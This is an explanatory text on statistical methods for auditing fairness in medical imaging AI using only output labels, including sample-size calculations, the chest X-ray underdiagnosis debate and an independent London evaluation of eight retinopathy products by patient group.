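Assume that the scores of diseased and healthy patients follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. In group A, a specificity of 0.80 puts the threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the average healthy patient, and a sensitivity of 0.90 puts it 1.28 below the average diseased patient. The two averages are therefore 2.12 standard deviations apart. In group B, the threshold is 1.28 above the healthy average and 0.84 below the diseased average, so the distance is again 2.12. For normal scores of equal width, the AUC depends only on this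 distance d:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The AUC is 0.93 in both groups, so the software separates ill from healthy patients equally well in each. The threshold is 0.44 standard deviations higher in group B, relative to each group's own scores. Lowering it by that amount for group B would give both groups the same sensitivity and specificity.

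The same labels would also result if, in group B, the scores of diseased patients were twice as spread out as those of healthy ones. The AUC for group B would then be 0.91. If the hospital lowered the threshold until the software caught 90% of diseased patients in group B, specificity would fall to 66%, and about one healthy patient in three would receive a false alarm. Without any assumption about the shape of the score distributions, the AUC of each group could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher AUC. One more operating point for group B, near 90% sensitivity, would show whether specificity there is closer to 80% or 66%.

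Labels rule out the threshold as the whole explanation for a difference between groups if both sensitivity and specificity are lower in group B than in group A. No threshold can then give group B the results of group A, because lowering the threshold never reduces false alarms and raising it never finds more disease. If one error rate is higher and the other lower, the threshold remains a possible cause. Even then, finding out why one group's scores are lower requires experiments on the images themselves.

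### Equal error rates or equal predictive values

A vendor might promise that its software treats two groups alike in every respect that the table can show. If the disease is more common in one group, this is generally impossible. In terms of odds, which are a probability divided by its complement, the formula for the positive predictive value (PPV) becomes:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

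Predictive values depend on prevalence as well as on sensitivity and specificity. If useful software has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different prevalences, its positive predictive values will differ unless it raises no false alarms, and its negative predictive values will differ unless it misses no cases. At a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, a flag is correct 53% of the time in a group with a prevalence of 20%, but 19% of the time in a group with a prevalence of 5%. Raising the 19% to 53% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 96% in the second group, which would make the false alarm rates 20% in the first group and 4% in the second.

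Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, notes that the same difficulty affects calibrated scores, which generally can't have equal error rates across groups with different prevalence. The auditor therefore has to choose a criterion before the test, based on how the hospital uses the software. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, recommend judging missed cases and false alarms separately at the threshold clinicians will use, because they harm patients in different ways. This approach works well with labels. In triage, where an unflagged patient waits longer, sensitivity in each group should come first. Predictive values matter more to a doctor deciding whether a flag justifies an invasive test.

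### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray classifiers

The best-known dispute about fairness in medical imaging concerns thresholds and prevalence. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three public American datasets, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in all. They studied the label "no finding", which means that the model detects no disease. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease who receive this label, or one minus the sensitivity to any disease. The researchers had the scores, but anyone with labels and diagnoses could compute this rate.

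In MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. By contrast, in a dataset from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health, the rate was highest among men and patients over 80, though some of its subgroups were very small.

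Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that noise alone would increase both kinds of error, and concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed patients whom the health system already serves badly. Their argument rules out noise, but the threshold alone can explain the same inverse pattern in groups A and B.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, argued that using one threshold for all patients, as the 2021 study did, can be expected to produce unequal error rates if groups differ in age and disease. In CheXpert, another of the three datasets, 7% of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of White women under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%.

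A rough calculation shows that prevalence could produce a large gap between age groups without any bias in the training labels. The calculation assumes a perfectly calibrated model that can infer a patient's age group from the X-ray, with normally distributed scores as far apart as in groups A and B. If 7% of older patients and 15% of younger ones have no findings, the model correctly raises its probability of "no finding" for everyone in the younger group, which has the same effect as moving the threshold by 0.40 standard deviations. If it missed 10% of diseased patients in the older group, it would miss 19% in the younger one. This does not prove that prevalence produced the gaps of 2021, and the explanation works less well where prevalence hardly differs, as between White and Asian women in CheXpert.

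*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critical reply. According to The Pathologist, a trade magazine, the original researchers conceded several points, including the effect of prevalence, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that need attention before clinical use. They had argued in 2021 that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs, because a missed patient goes without treatment whatever the statistical reason. They seem right on this point, since explaining the disparity by prevalence changes the remedy but does not help the patients who are missed.

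Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise missed cases, but it could also create large differences in false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the hospital would need to know every patient's group, that people's racial self-identification varies, and that small combined groups provide too little data to set a threshold. The choice of criterion matters too. When they calculated the share of patients labelled "no finding" who were ill, the results tended to favour women over men and younger over older patients, largely because fewer young patients are sick.

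Later models show similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) studied models trained on images together with text, and found that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms, so the threshold remains a possible cause. Alluhaibi's review reports sensitivity gaps of 6 to 28 percentage points by sex, age or race in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It does not average them because the studies defined a gap in incompatible ways.

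*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on thresholds, using rare findings on chest X-rays. The researchers kept a model's scores fixed and changed only the thresholds. The original thresholds maximised the F1 score, which balances sensitivity and positive predictive value, as did those in the 2021 study. The new thresholds maximised sensitivity in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of flags correct. In VinDr-CXR, a dataset with 1,500 test images, the share of missed cases fell from 51% to 16% in the worst-served sex and from 63% to 13% in the worst-served age group. Flags for rare findings rose about eightfold, from 5 to 39 per 100 studies. The percentages of missed cases are imprecise because the test set contained only 56 rare findings and half the images lacked usable information on sex.

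On the much larger MIMIC-CXR test set, the new thresholds also reduced missed cases in the worst-served group, whether Pham and colleagues divided patients by sex, age, race or insurance. But the gaps between groups did not close. The share of cases missed in the worst-served racial group fell from 95% to 88%, while the overall share fell from 87% to 74%, so this group ended up further behind the average. A threshold can strongly affect who gets missed without being the reason one group fares worse than another.

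Other recent studies avoid thresholds. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares the AUC in each group with the overall AUC, so differences in prevalence do not distort the result. This comparison requires scores, and it would not detect the disparity in the example above, where the AUC is 0.93 in both groups but group B has twice as many missed cases. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) measures bias by the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity. Sameni shows that this curve depends on prevalence, so two groups can differ on it even if the software separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both.

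Researchers also disagree about whether to expect equal performance across groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* assumes that no group's X-rays are harder to classify, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues think difficulty often varies, for example with age.

### When the reference standard is wrong

So far we have assumed that the diagnoses are correct. If the reference standard contains more errors for one group than for another, an audit can find a gap that does not exist or miss one that does. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 ill and 800 healthy patients. In group A, the reference standard is correct, and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Here are three possibilities for group B.

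| Group B | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True specificity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors missed 60 ill patients; software works as in group A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Doctors missed 60 ill patients; software misses the same 60 | 63% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Records list 40 healthy patients as ill; software works as in group A | 90% | 77% | 90% | 90% |

In the top row, the software correctly flags 54 of the 60 patients whom the doctors missed, but the audit counts all 54 as false alarms, so fair software seems to overdiagnose group B. In the middle row, the software has learned the doctors' mistake. It catches 126 of the other 140 ill patients, so the audit reports 90% sensitivity and finds no gap, although the software misses more than a third of all ill patients in group B. In the bottom row, an error affecting only 5% of healthy patients creates a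 sensitivity gap of 13 percentage points.

Bernhardt and colleagues make the arguments behind the top two rows. The 2021 study split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any bias in the diagnoses was present in both. An unfair model might then show no gap, and a fair one might show a gap because it avoided the doctors' errors. They also see a contradiction in the study's reasoning. The study blames the model for the gap, which requires trusting the test diagnoses, but these came from the same source as the training diagnoses that supposedly biased the model.

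This is a good reason to distrust the size of the gaps, but it does not explain them away. If doctors had underdiagnosed a group and the model were fair, the audit should show extra false alarms in that group, as in the top row. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found extra missed cases and fewer false alarms. An error like the one in the bottom row could produce extra missed cases. There is some reason to suspect such an error, because software extracted the datasets' diagnoses from the text of radiologists' reports. When CheXpert's creators compared a subset of its labels with radiologists' own annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had examined how well such software works for different groups of patients.

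Errors in the diagnoses can also affect the threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes an experiment on mammograms in which the researchers changed 30% of the breast density labels in one subgroup, all in the same direction, before training. The effect on fairness depended on the subgroup's size and on how easily a model could recognise that subgroup's images. The study also warns developers to check whether their validation data contain the same bias, since they may use those data to choose the threshold. A label-only auditor would see the resulting gap but not the faulty data that caused it.

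Bernhardt and colleagues regard new, unbiased diagnoses as the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one. An auditor who can recheck only some patients might start with those whose software result differs from their recorded diagnosis. That would uncover the 54 patients in the top row who were wrongly counted as false alarms, but none of the 60 in the middle row, whom both the doctors and the software classified as healthy. To find any of those 60, the auditor also has to recheck a random sample of patients whose result and diagnosis match.

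## How many cases a label-only fairness audit needs

Confirmed diagnoses are expensive, whether an expert panel rechecks old images or a hospital waits for biopsy results. An auditor comparing two groups of patients should therefore work out in advance how many diagnoses the comparison requires. For a test of equal opportunity, the number of diseased patients in the smaller group matters most.

### A fixed sample

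Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 85% in group B. Before looking for such a gap, the auditor chooses two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a gap when the sensitivities are equal. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. If the groups are the same size and have sensitivities p₁ and p₂, the number of diseased patients needed in each is roughly:

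n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. To detect a difference between sensitivities of 85% and 90%, n is 683 diseased patients per group. If 5% of patients have the disease, a random sample needs about 13,700 images per group, one per patient, to include that many diseased patients.

| Sensitivities to tell apart | Diseased patients per group | Images per group at 5% prevalence |
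|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 197 | 3,900 |
| 85% and 90% | 683 | 13,700 |
| 88% and 90% | 3,839 | 76,800 |

*Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) works through a similar case for radiologists. Distinguishing 95% accuracy from 90% takes 435 patients per group. If two methods are tested on the same patients, 438 in total are enough, because each patient's two results can be compared. A fairness audit can't save cases this way, since its two groups consist of different people.

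With only 100 diseased patients per group, the auditor can estimate the gap to within about 9 percentage points. A measured gap of 5 points could mean that the software is anywhere from 14 points worse to 4 points better in group B. The chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points is only about 19%. Adding patients to the larger group helps little, because even with unlimited patients in group A, the margin is still 7 points if group B has 100 diseased patients.

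Measuring each group separately takes fewer cases, but the gap between two groups has a wider margin of error than either group's result. By Monti and colleagues' formula, 138 diseased patients are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points. Two such estimates give the gap only to within 7 points. Walston and colleagues used a related formula to set a minimum of 139 tuberculosis patients per sex for one study, and estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small for an analysis by sex.

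Finding no significant gap does not show that the groups fare equally. To show that the gap is under 5 points, the auditor needs about 620 diseased patients per group if sensitivity is exactly 90% in both groups. If it is 90% in one and 87% in the other, the auditor needs about 3,100 per group, because the true gap is only 2 points below the limit.

Statistical parity requires no diagnoses and takes far fewer images to test. Distinguishing a flag rate of 15% from one of 20% takes about 900 images per group.

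### Small groups and many comparisons

Groups shrink quickly when auditors combine characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. An archive of 20,000 patients with a prevalence of 5% contains 1,000 diseased patients, and a group that makes up 1% of them has 10. If the software's true sensitivity in that group is 90%, it still has a 7% chance of catching seven or fewer. An auditor who examines 40 such groups should expect about three to show a sensitivity of 70% or less by chance.

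The same thing happens in real hospital data. In *FairLens*, Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020) audited a model that predicts diagnoses from patients' earlier records. They ranked 432 groups, defined by gender, ethnicity, age and insurance, by disparity score. The scores varied most among the smallest groups, and the top-ranked group had 16 members. Such a ranking can suggest where to collect more data, but it is weak evidence that the model treats the top group worst.

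An audit can also miss real gaps when groups are small. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient records for 16 diseases. They measured the gap in sensitivity or in false alarm rate, whichever was larger, and calculated the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect. Between age groups, the gap averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 diseased patients, enough to reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. When they grouped patients by both race and insurance, the smallest group had about three diseased patients, and the calculated detectable gap was 102 points, above the maximum possible gap of 100.

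For very small groups, auditors can calculate which results would count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives an example for statistical parity. If 30% of all people receive a negative decision, a group of 10 must have at least six negative decisions before the test finds that the model disadvantages it. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted the same 15-point gap in groups of different sizes. Their method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. They recommend calling an unconfirmed group "unresolved" and publishing its size and confidence interval. Calling it fair instead would reward vendors for testing on few minority patients.

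Testing many groups also produces false findings. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%, even if the software is perfectly fair. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons the level becomes 0.25%, and the auditor needs about 1,300 diseased patients per group to detect a difference between 85% and 90%, almost twice as many as before. Roy and colleagues used a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among reported gaps. It reduces power less, but the auditor has to accept that some reported gaps may be wrong.

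### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

If the gap is very large, a fixed sample uses far more cases than are needed to detect it. But an auditor who repeats an ordinary test after each case and stops at the first significant result will, with enough repetitions, fail even fair software. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence before stopping.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed such a test for fairness audits. The auditor first sets a tolerance δ, for example 5 percentage points, then submits cases in random order and counts the flags in each group. After every case, the auditor compares two explanations of the labels so far. One is the pair of flag rates that fits best among all pairs more than δ apart, which would be a violation. The other is the best-fitting pair no more than δ apart, which would comply. The test statistic is the logarithm of a likelihood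 ratio:

Λ = log (probability of the labels under the best violating pair / probability under the best compliant pair)

The auditor reports a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, where the labels are 16 times as probable under the violating pair as under the compliant pair. The auditor accepts the software if Λ falls to −1.56, where the labels are almost five times as probable under the compliant pair. The audit continues while Λ is between these boundaries. If the cases or the budget of 4,000 queries run out first, the result is inconclusive.

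To audit sensitivity, the auditor submits only diseased patients. Suppose the software flags 95 of 100 patients in group A and 80 of 100 in group B. The best violating pair is 95% and 80%, and the best compliant pair is about 91% and 86%. The labels are about 12 times as probable under the violating pair, which is not enough to end the audit, even with a measured gap of 15 points. If the software had flagged 90 patients in each group, the labels would be only about twice as probable under the compliant pair, and the audit would also continue.

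Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, comparing men with women. They ran each audit 20 times. For statistical parity, they needed the following average numbers of queries.

| Dataset and true gap in flag rates | Labels | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey, 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
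| Adult, 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The size of the gap affected the number of queries more than the level of access did. With labels alone, the 17-point gap took less than a tenth as many queries as the 9-point gap. The number of queries also varied widely between individual audits. On the survey data, label-only audits had a standard deviation of 1,345 queries, and a quarter of these audits ended without a verdict.

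The audits with scores and logits compared the groups' average scores or average logits, with separate tolerances, whereas the legal or clinical question usually concerns flags. For example, if the software gave every patient in group A a score of 0.98 and every patient in group B a score of 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 would flag everyone in both groups, but the average scores would differ by 0.36. The drop from 2,349 queries to 708 therefore comes partly from measuring a different quantity.

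Equal opportunity was harder to test. On the Adult data, two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, just above the tolerance of 5. The label-only audits were inconclusive in 80% and 70% of runs, and the rest correctly reported a violation. Scores and logits brought no consistent improvement. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also used a fixed sample of all 3,362 relevant cases, which gave the right answer every time, as expected, because they had calculated that answer from the same cases. In practice, an auditor wants to know about future patients, so an inconclusive result is often appropriate when the gap is close to the tolerance.

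Another weakness of the test is that its boundaries come from a theory of simpler hypotheses, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error rates for them. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) uses a method that limits the chance of a false finding, however often the auditor checks the results. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets before each case on the direction of the model's error. If the model has no average error, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a stake of 20 is significant at the 5% level.

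For ten groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the target to 200 in any one group. Bharti and colleagues compared this correction with combining the stakes across groups. Multiplying the stakes works quickly if the model is faulty in most groups, but very slowly if it is faulty in only one. Averaging them performs much like the Bonferroni correction when only one group has a fault. An equal mixture of the product and the average came close to the fastest method in both situations.

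The researchers also tested the method on ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies many kinds of medical images. The ten groups were types of image, such as chest X-rays and mammograms, and the average error was at least 5 points in eight of them. The mixture was among the fastest methods here, and it nearly matched the fastest after the researchers had corrected every group except colon endoscopy. A hospital could use the same approach for patient groups, but it has two limits. A combined stake shows that something is wrong in at least one group, but not which one. With labels alone, missed cases and false alarms can also cancel out, so an average error of zero means only that the software flags as many patients as are ill.

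### More queries or deeper access

The score audits changed the question, so they can't show how much deeper access helps an auditor answer the original one. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) kept the question fixed. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five input features, rewarding or penalising unfairness during training so that the classifiers' gaps varied widely. The auditor was a neural network trained on 1,155 of these classifiers and their known gaps. It then estimated the gaps of classifiers it had not seen.

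Goyal and colleagues varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the auditing network, and its access to the classifier. At the lowest level of access, the network received only the classifier's predictions. Higher levels added the logit and then the hidden layers, one at a time. With auditing networks of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error of the estimated gap by 4 to 10 points. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large auditing network, the estimates were quite accurate from predictions alone.

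This is because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs, and the main source of error is having too few of them. The result should therefore carry over to image classifiers, although the exact figures won't. The experiment measured only the gap in average predictions, which requires no diagnoses, and no auditor of medical software has a thousand similar products with known gaps to learn from. The experiment also assumed honest answers, and access mattered much more when Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who returned false ones.

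### Choosing which images to submit

An auditor could submit the cases whose answers would be most informative instead of drawing cases at random. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) analyse how far this can reduce the number of queries needed to test statistical parity. They start from random sampling, where the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of groups and to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

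In this method, each query consists of one person from every group, and the answer shows only which of these people the model treats differently. The auditor assumes the model belongs to a known family and keeps a list of the comparison patterns consistent with the answers so far. If every pattern on the list predicts the same answer to a query, the auditor skips that query.

Ajarra and Basu prove a lower bound on the number of queries any strategy needs to guarantee success. The bound depends on how freely models in the family can change individual answers. For each query on a long list, the family may contain a model that differs from a reference model on that query alone. To rule out all these differences, an auditor has to check the queries one by one, because the answer to one gives no information about the others. The longer such a list can be, the less the auditor gains from choosing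 queries instead of sampling them at random. If there is no limit to its length, choosing has no guaranteed advantage.

This bound applies to learning where the model treats the groups differently, which is more than an auditor needs to measure a single overall gap. In medical imaging, the list would be very long, because deep networks are so flexible that the answer for one image could probably be changed without affecting thousands of others. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies a related problem, in which audits must remain valid after permitted changes to a model. It finds that testing statistical parity in this sense can require more samples than learning the model itself.

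Practical methods without such guarantees can still reduce the number of queries, but some require more than labels. For example, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which selects texts for fairness audits of language models, relies on a score for each text.

### Searching for a group nobody has named

All these calculations assume the auditor knows which groups to compare. But the patients the software serves worst may share a combination of characteristics that nobody thought to test. If a group definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 59,048 possible groups besides the whole population.

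Searching through the possible patient groups is computationally hard in general. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) starts from a result by Kearns and colleagues, who showed that finding a disadvantaged group is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding the best rule of a given type when no rule fits the data perfectly. A rule that uses patients' characteristics to predict the software's errors also defines a group that the software serves badly. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for agnostic learning except with very simple types of rule.

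A medical audit is usually limited more by data than by computing power. A laptop can check all 59,048 groups, but most of them will contain few or no diseased patients. Even for the 432 groups in *FairLens*, a Bonferroni correction would raise the number of diseased patients needed per group to distinguish 85% sensitivity from 90% from 683 to about 1,900. The correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, but a group of 16 people is far too small even without the correction.

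Auditors can avoid correcting for every group they examine by splitting the data. They search one half freely for groups with suspicious results, then test the worst group on the other half as if they had named it from the start, although this test uses only half the patients. Power also depends on the choice of test. *FairTree* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly splits people into groups with different errors. In simulations with 500 cases, one version kept high power even when the minority made up only 20% of the sample, but another, based on randomly reshuffling the data, had low power throughout.

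### When diagnoses are scarcer than queries

Pitsiorlas and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues treat queries as the scarce resource in their experiments. In medical imaging, submitting another image is usually easy, but patients with both a confirmed diagnosis and a recorded group are scarce. If a hospital knows the ethnicity of only 60% of its patients, it needs about 22,800 images per group to get 13,700 it can use. The result may still mislead if the patients with missing records differ from the others.

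Sequential testing therefore helps in only some medical audits. If an expert panel has to diagnose each image, stopping early saves the panel's time. If the diagnoses are already in the archive, the auditor might as well use all of them. If the reference standard is two years of follow-up, as is common for negative screening mammograms, the hospital must enrol most of its patients before the first results arrive.

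An auditor who wants to compare only sensitivities can avoid the 13,700 images by taking 683 diseased patients per group directly from pathology records. But those records cover only patients whom a doctor sent for a biopsy or an operation. Monti and colleagues warn that this selection distorts results, and blame it for the lasting belief that breast MRI has low specificity. It can also distort fairness audits. If doctors send patients from group B for biopsy only when the disease is advanced and easy to see, the software will appear more sensitive in group B than it is.

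The labels are little help in finding the missing diagnoses, because the flagged patients include only the cases the software caught. To measure sensitivity, an expert panel must also find the cases the software missed. If the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 5% of patients are ill, only about one unflagged patient in 180 has the disease. Records of later diagnoses, such as a cancer registry, are a cheaper way to find these missed cases.

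Hospitals can also pool their results. Seven hospitals with 100 diseased patients in each group would together have more than the 683 per group needed to tell 85% from 90%, provided they all use the same version of the software and the same threshold. They should compare the groups within each hospital before combining the figures. Otherwise, if most patients in group B attend a hospital with an older scanner, a difference between scanners could look like a difference between groups.

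## Independent tests of commercial products on patient images

Few independent tests of medical imaging software include enough diseased patients to compare groups reliably. Rudnicka and colleagues had enough when they ran eight commercial retinopathy products on images from the diabetic eye screening programme in North East London. They published results for each product by name in late 2025. Their data included 24,479 visits with disease serious enough to refer, from a population in which White, Black and South Asian patients are all well represented.

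### A sealed test in London

*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test worked. The hospital trust that runs the screening programme set up a secure server, and each vendor packaged its software to run there without an internet connection. The researchers sent the vendors 6,268 older images from 1,000 visits, without diagnoses. Both sides ran the software on these images, and the main test began only once their outputs matched.

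The main test used 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive visits in 2021 and 2022. No vendor had used images from this programme to develop its product. The software received the images under a coded visit number, with no information about the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. The human grades and patient details stayed in a separate location, and the researchers linked them to the software's results afterwards.

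Getting from the invitation to a verified installation took between 96 and 460 days, partly because some vendors had trouble adapting cloud software to run offline. Processing all the images took one product 13.5 hours and another 105 days, though the researchers cut the longest run to 15 days by splitting the images into batches.

For the analysis, each visit had a positive or negative result from each product, so the researchers could report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but not the AUC or calibration. Six of the eight products also had a second threshold, meant for more severe disease.

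### Results for eight named products

The English programme refers patients who have moderate-to-severe retinopathy, proliferative retinopathy (in which fragile new blood vessels threaten sight), or maculopathy (damage near the centre of the retina). In the table, a false alarm is a positive result for a patient with none of these conditions. The last column gives the share of all visits that a human would still have to grade.

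| Product | Sensitivity, all referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | False alarm rate | Visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
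| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

The products differed much more in their sensitivity to referable disease as a whole than to its dangerous forms. About three quarters of the referable cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy, for which sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. For moderate-to-severe retinopathy, it ranged from 96.7% to 99.8%.

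Many of the false alarms came from patients who had mild retinopathy. A positive result can mean retinopathy of any severity, but the programme does not refer mild cases. These patients accounted for about half of EyeArt's false alarms. Among patients with no retinopathy, the false alarm rate ranged from 4.3% for MONA to 61.4% for NEC.

Labels alone are enough to rank some products. At the thresholds used, EyeArt found more referable disease than Eyecheckup AI or DRISTi and raised fewer false alarms than either. MONA and NEC can't be ranked this way, because MONA raised far fewer false alarms but missed far more disease.

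The programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. Only Remidio met both standards. Falling short matters less here because the researchers want to use the software to decide which images a human should grade, so a false alarm would lead to extra grading rather than a hospital appointment. Even NEC would remove about a quarter of visits from the graders' workload, and MONA would remove more than three quarters.

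Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did at least as well as the programme's first-stage graders at detecting moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. This conclusion depends on what counts as a detection. First-stage graders classified 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and every product reached that figure. But the graders recorded at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of these cases, which is closer to what a positive result from the software means. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded 98.4%. The stricter comparison is a little less appropriate for MONA, which flags fewer than half of patients with mild retinopathy, so its positive result is closer to a referral decision.

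### Was performance equitable?

The paper's summary reports "equitable performance across population subgroups", and *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025), from the British optometrists' association AOP, repeated the claim. Sensitivity for referable disease looks less even between White and Black patients. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Product | Sensitivity, White patients | Sensitivity, Black patients | False alarms, White | False alarms, Black |
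|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retmarker | 87.6% (86.7–88.4) | 80.3% (79.1–81.4) | 32.5% | 23.6% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% (90.3–91.7) | 83.9% (82.8–84.9) | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% (91.7–93.0) | 87.4% (86.4–88.3) | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Remidio | 87.8% (86.9–88.6) | 85.3% (84.3–86.3) | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 96.4% (95.9–96.9) | 94.2% (93.5–94.9) | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| NEC | 99.1% (98.9–99.3) | 98.2% (97.8–98.5) | 70.5% | 69.3% |
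| EyeArt | 97.8% (97.4–98.1) | 98.5% (98.1–98.8) | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| MONA | 82.5% (81.6–83.5) | 84.0% (82.9–85.0) | 10.0% | 16.3% |

Six products had lower sensitivity in Black patients than in White patients, with no overlap between the two groups' intervals. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they treat repeat visits by the same person as independent, but that can't account for gaps of 5 to 7 percentage points. DRISTi missed 16% of referable cases in Black patients and 9% in White patients. Sensitivity in South Asian patients was usually between the levels for Black and White patients.

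Differences in severity explain only a small part of these gaps. In Fajtl and colleagues' patient counts, mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which the software is worst at detecting, made up about 78% of referable cases in Black patients and 70% in White patients. If each product had detected each grade equally well in both groups, this difference would have lowered its sensitivity in Black patients by only about 1 percentage point. For Retmarker and DRISTi, the threshold could be part of the cause, since Black patients also had fewer false alarms. The threshold does not explain the gaps for OphtAI and Remidio, which had both lower sensitivity and more false alarms in Black patients.

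The claim of equity has better support for severe disease. For moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy, sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points across groups. The study had about 400 visits by Black patients with proliferative disease and 700 by White patients, so the difference in sensitivity between these two groups has a margin of error of about 2 points. The data therefore rule out a large gap but not a small one. A small gap can still matter when sensitivity is this high, because a fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of missed patients.

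The researchers set an equity standard in advance for the precision of the study's estimates. They wanted enough visits for the lower ends of the groups' confidence intervals to lie within one percentage point of each other if the software detected proliferative disease equally well in each group. This standard ensures that the study measures performance about equally precisely in every group, but it doesn't set a limit on how large a gap in performance is acceptable. The researchers judged the gaps from graphs and percentage-point differences.

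Performance did not vary systematically with sex or neighbourhood deprivation, but it did vary with age. MONA caught 88.5% of referable cases in patients aged 30 to 44 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. DRISTi instead caught more in the oldest group (88.9%) than in patients under 30 (79.4%), but it also raised false alarms for 66% of the oldest patients and 27% of the youngest. Even for severe disease, sensitivity differed by up to 7 percentage points in comparisons involving older groups. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge the weaker results in the oldest group and suggest cataracts and small pupils as likely causes, since both spoil the photographs. They note that human graders also did worse with older patients.

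So the summary's wording is too broad. The study's results support the claim that performance is similar across ethnic groups, to within a few points, for severe disease. For referable disease as a whole, they support it for some products, such as EyeArt, but not for Retmarker, DRISTi or OphtAI.

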